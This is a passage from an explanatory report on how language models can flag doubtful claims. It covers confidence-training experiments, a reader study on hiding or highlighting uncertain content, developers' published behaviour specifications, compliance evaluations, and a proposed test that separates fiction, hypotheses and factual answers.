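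They had grades only for final answers, not for individual steps, so training combined the step confidences into one number and applied the reward they had derived for whole answers. One way to combine the confidences is to multiply them. Ten steps at 80% give 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, which may be a fair estimate for the final answer even if 80% is far too high for the faulty steps. The other way is to take the lowest confidence. The model can then reach 11% only by giving at least one step 11%, so training pushes it to find the weakest step.

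The next table shows results on the very hard BeyondAIME problems, with GPT-5 judging which claims were right. The last column, calculated from the published scores, is the average confidence in right claims divided by the average confidence in wrong ones.

| Model | Claims that were right | AUROC | Confidence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 56% | 0.62 | 1.03 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiplied | 50% | 0.74 | 1.20 |
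| Qwen3-4B, lowest step | 54% | 0.79 | 1.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 0.72 | 1.02 |

Training on the lowest step worked best and made the flags noticeably more informative. But the resulting AUROC of 0.79 is below the 0.86 that the same model reached for whole answers, and the flags would still mark many correct steps and miss many errors. The confidence values were also poorly calibrated, with an average error of about 0.26. An operator would have to rescale them on graded claims for a threshold of 0.75 to be meaningful.

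The critic network did well on whole answers but was no use for single claims. Its confidence dropped where the model reached a contradiction rather than at the earlier step that caused it.

Of all these methods, claim-level flags come closest to speculation on request. The guess stays in the text, the reader can see which part is doubtful, and the operator decides how doubtful a claim must be to get flagged. But Wu and colleagues tested them only in mathematics, where a wrong final answer shows that there was an earlier mistake. A biography has no final answer to grade, so training would need another source of labels.

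### How readers respond to doubtful content

In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) tested whether marking doubtful content helps readers. They showed each of 148 IBM employees AI-written biographies in one of five forms: plain text, with the doubtful parts highlighted, with the reliable parts highlighted, with the doubtful parts replaced by "[..]", or with the doubtful parts made vague, so that "moving to Paris in 1950" became "moving to another country in the 1950s".

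Each participant read four biographies and, after each one, judged whether a related statement was true. They could open the person's Wikipedia page to check. Trust and perceived correctness are on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Form of the text | Trust in the system | Perceived correctness | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.22 | 3.15 | 78% |
| Doubtful parts highlighted | 3.23 | 2.78 | 66% |
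| Reliable parts highlighted | 3.31 | 3.17 | 78% |
| Doubtful parts removed | 3.87 | 3.77 | 86% |
| Doubtful parts made vague | 3.87 | 3.78 | 90% |

Removing or blurring doubtful content raised trust and perceived correctness above the other three forms. Participants who saw these versions also judged more statements correctly than those who saw the doubtful parts highlighted. They didn't rate the shortened texts as significantly less complete, which surprised the researchers.

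The experiment favoured hiding in two ways, so it is weaker evidence against marked guesses than it looks. First, human annotators had already checked every fact, so the "doubtful" parts were the false ones, about 43% of the total. Removing them made the texts more accurate, and readers were right to trust them more. A real system with an AUROC of 0.8 would remove many true statements and leave false ones in a text that readers trust more. Second, participants could reject a false statement just because it no longer appeared in the biography.

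The highlighted group's 66% isn't significantly below the 78% for plain text, but it isn't evidence that colour alone helps people use doubtful information. That group also opened the Wikipedia page least often, 37% of the time against 56% to 60% for the others, although this difference could be chance. An earlier experiment that Do and Geyer cite found that verbal hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but...", reduced overreliance and improved people's judgements. The form of the mark may therefore matter as much as its accuracy, and an operator who wants to show guesses should test several forms on real users.

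### Developers' written rules

Whether a model marks its guesses by default depends partly on how its developer trains it. The Model Spec, published by OpenAI, describes how the company intends its models to behave and ranks rules and instructions by authority. Since September 2025 the order, from highest to lowest, has been Root, System, Developer, User and Guideline. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with higher authority. An operator's instructions have Developer authority.

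*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists "Do not lie" as a user-level rule in the February 2025 version and "Express uncertainty" as only a guideline, the lowest level. On that ranking, an operator can ask for more hedges or fewer, and the model should comply. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* adds that customisation should never override principles above guideline level. OpenAI encourages outside developers to follow this but doesn't require it. An August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

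*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for Claude, and says that it plays a crucial role in training. Its idea of "performative assertions" bears directly on speculation. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* (thezvi) explains that Anthropic uses the term for what Claude says when it plays devil's advocate or another character. A false sentence in a short story is not a fabrication, because nobody presents it as fact.

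A ranking of instructions determines whether an operator's preference about hedging overrides the default, and the idea of a performative assertion determines which sentences that preference should apply to. Brainstorming falls between fiction and fact because a hypothesis isn't a sincere claim, but the user may act on it as if it were. A hypothesis therefore needs a label, unlike a line of fictional dialogue.

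*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the 596 prompts OpenAI uses to measure how often its models comply with the Model Spec. Each prompt is a short conversation that tests one clause of the Spec, and GPT-5 Thinking grades the reply. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. The prompts cover 225 clauses, with an average of two or three prompts per clause, which is enough to notice a model that never expresses doubt but far too few to measure whether a model's expressed doubt matches its confidence.

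These prompts also don't show whether a model keeps fiction, brainstorming and factual claims separate, because each prompt tests a single clause and the difficulty arises when a conversation moves from one kind to another. SimpleQA, AA-Omniscience and HalluHard can't show this either, because they contain only requests for facts.

An operator could test this by asking a model to write a story about a chemist who discovers a new compound, then suggest five explanations for a real laboratory result, and then answer factual questions on the same subject. The model should need no hedges in the story, but it should label the explanations as hypotheses. Its factual answers should not cite the invented chemist or present any of the five explanations as an established finding. Repeating the conversation in a different order and with different instructions about guessing would show whether the operator's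 setting affects only the replies it is meant to affect.
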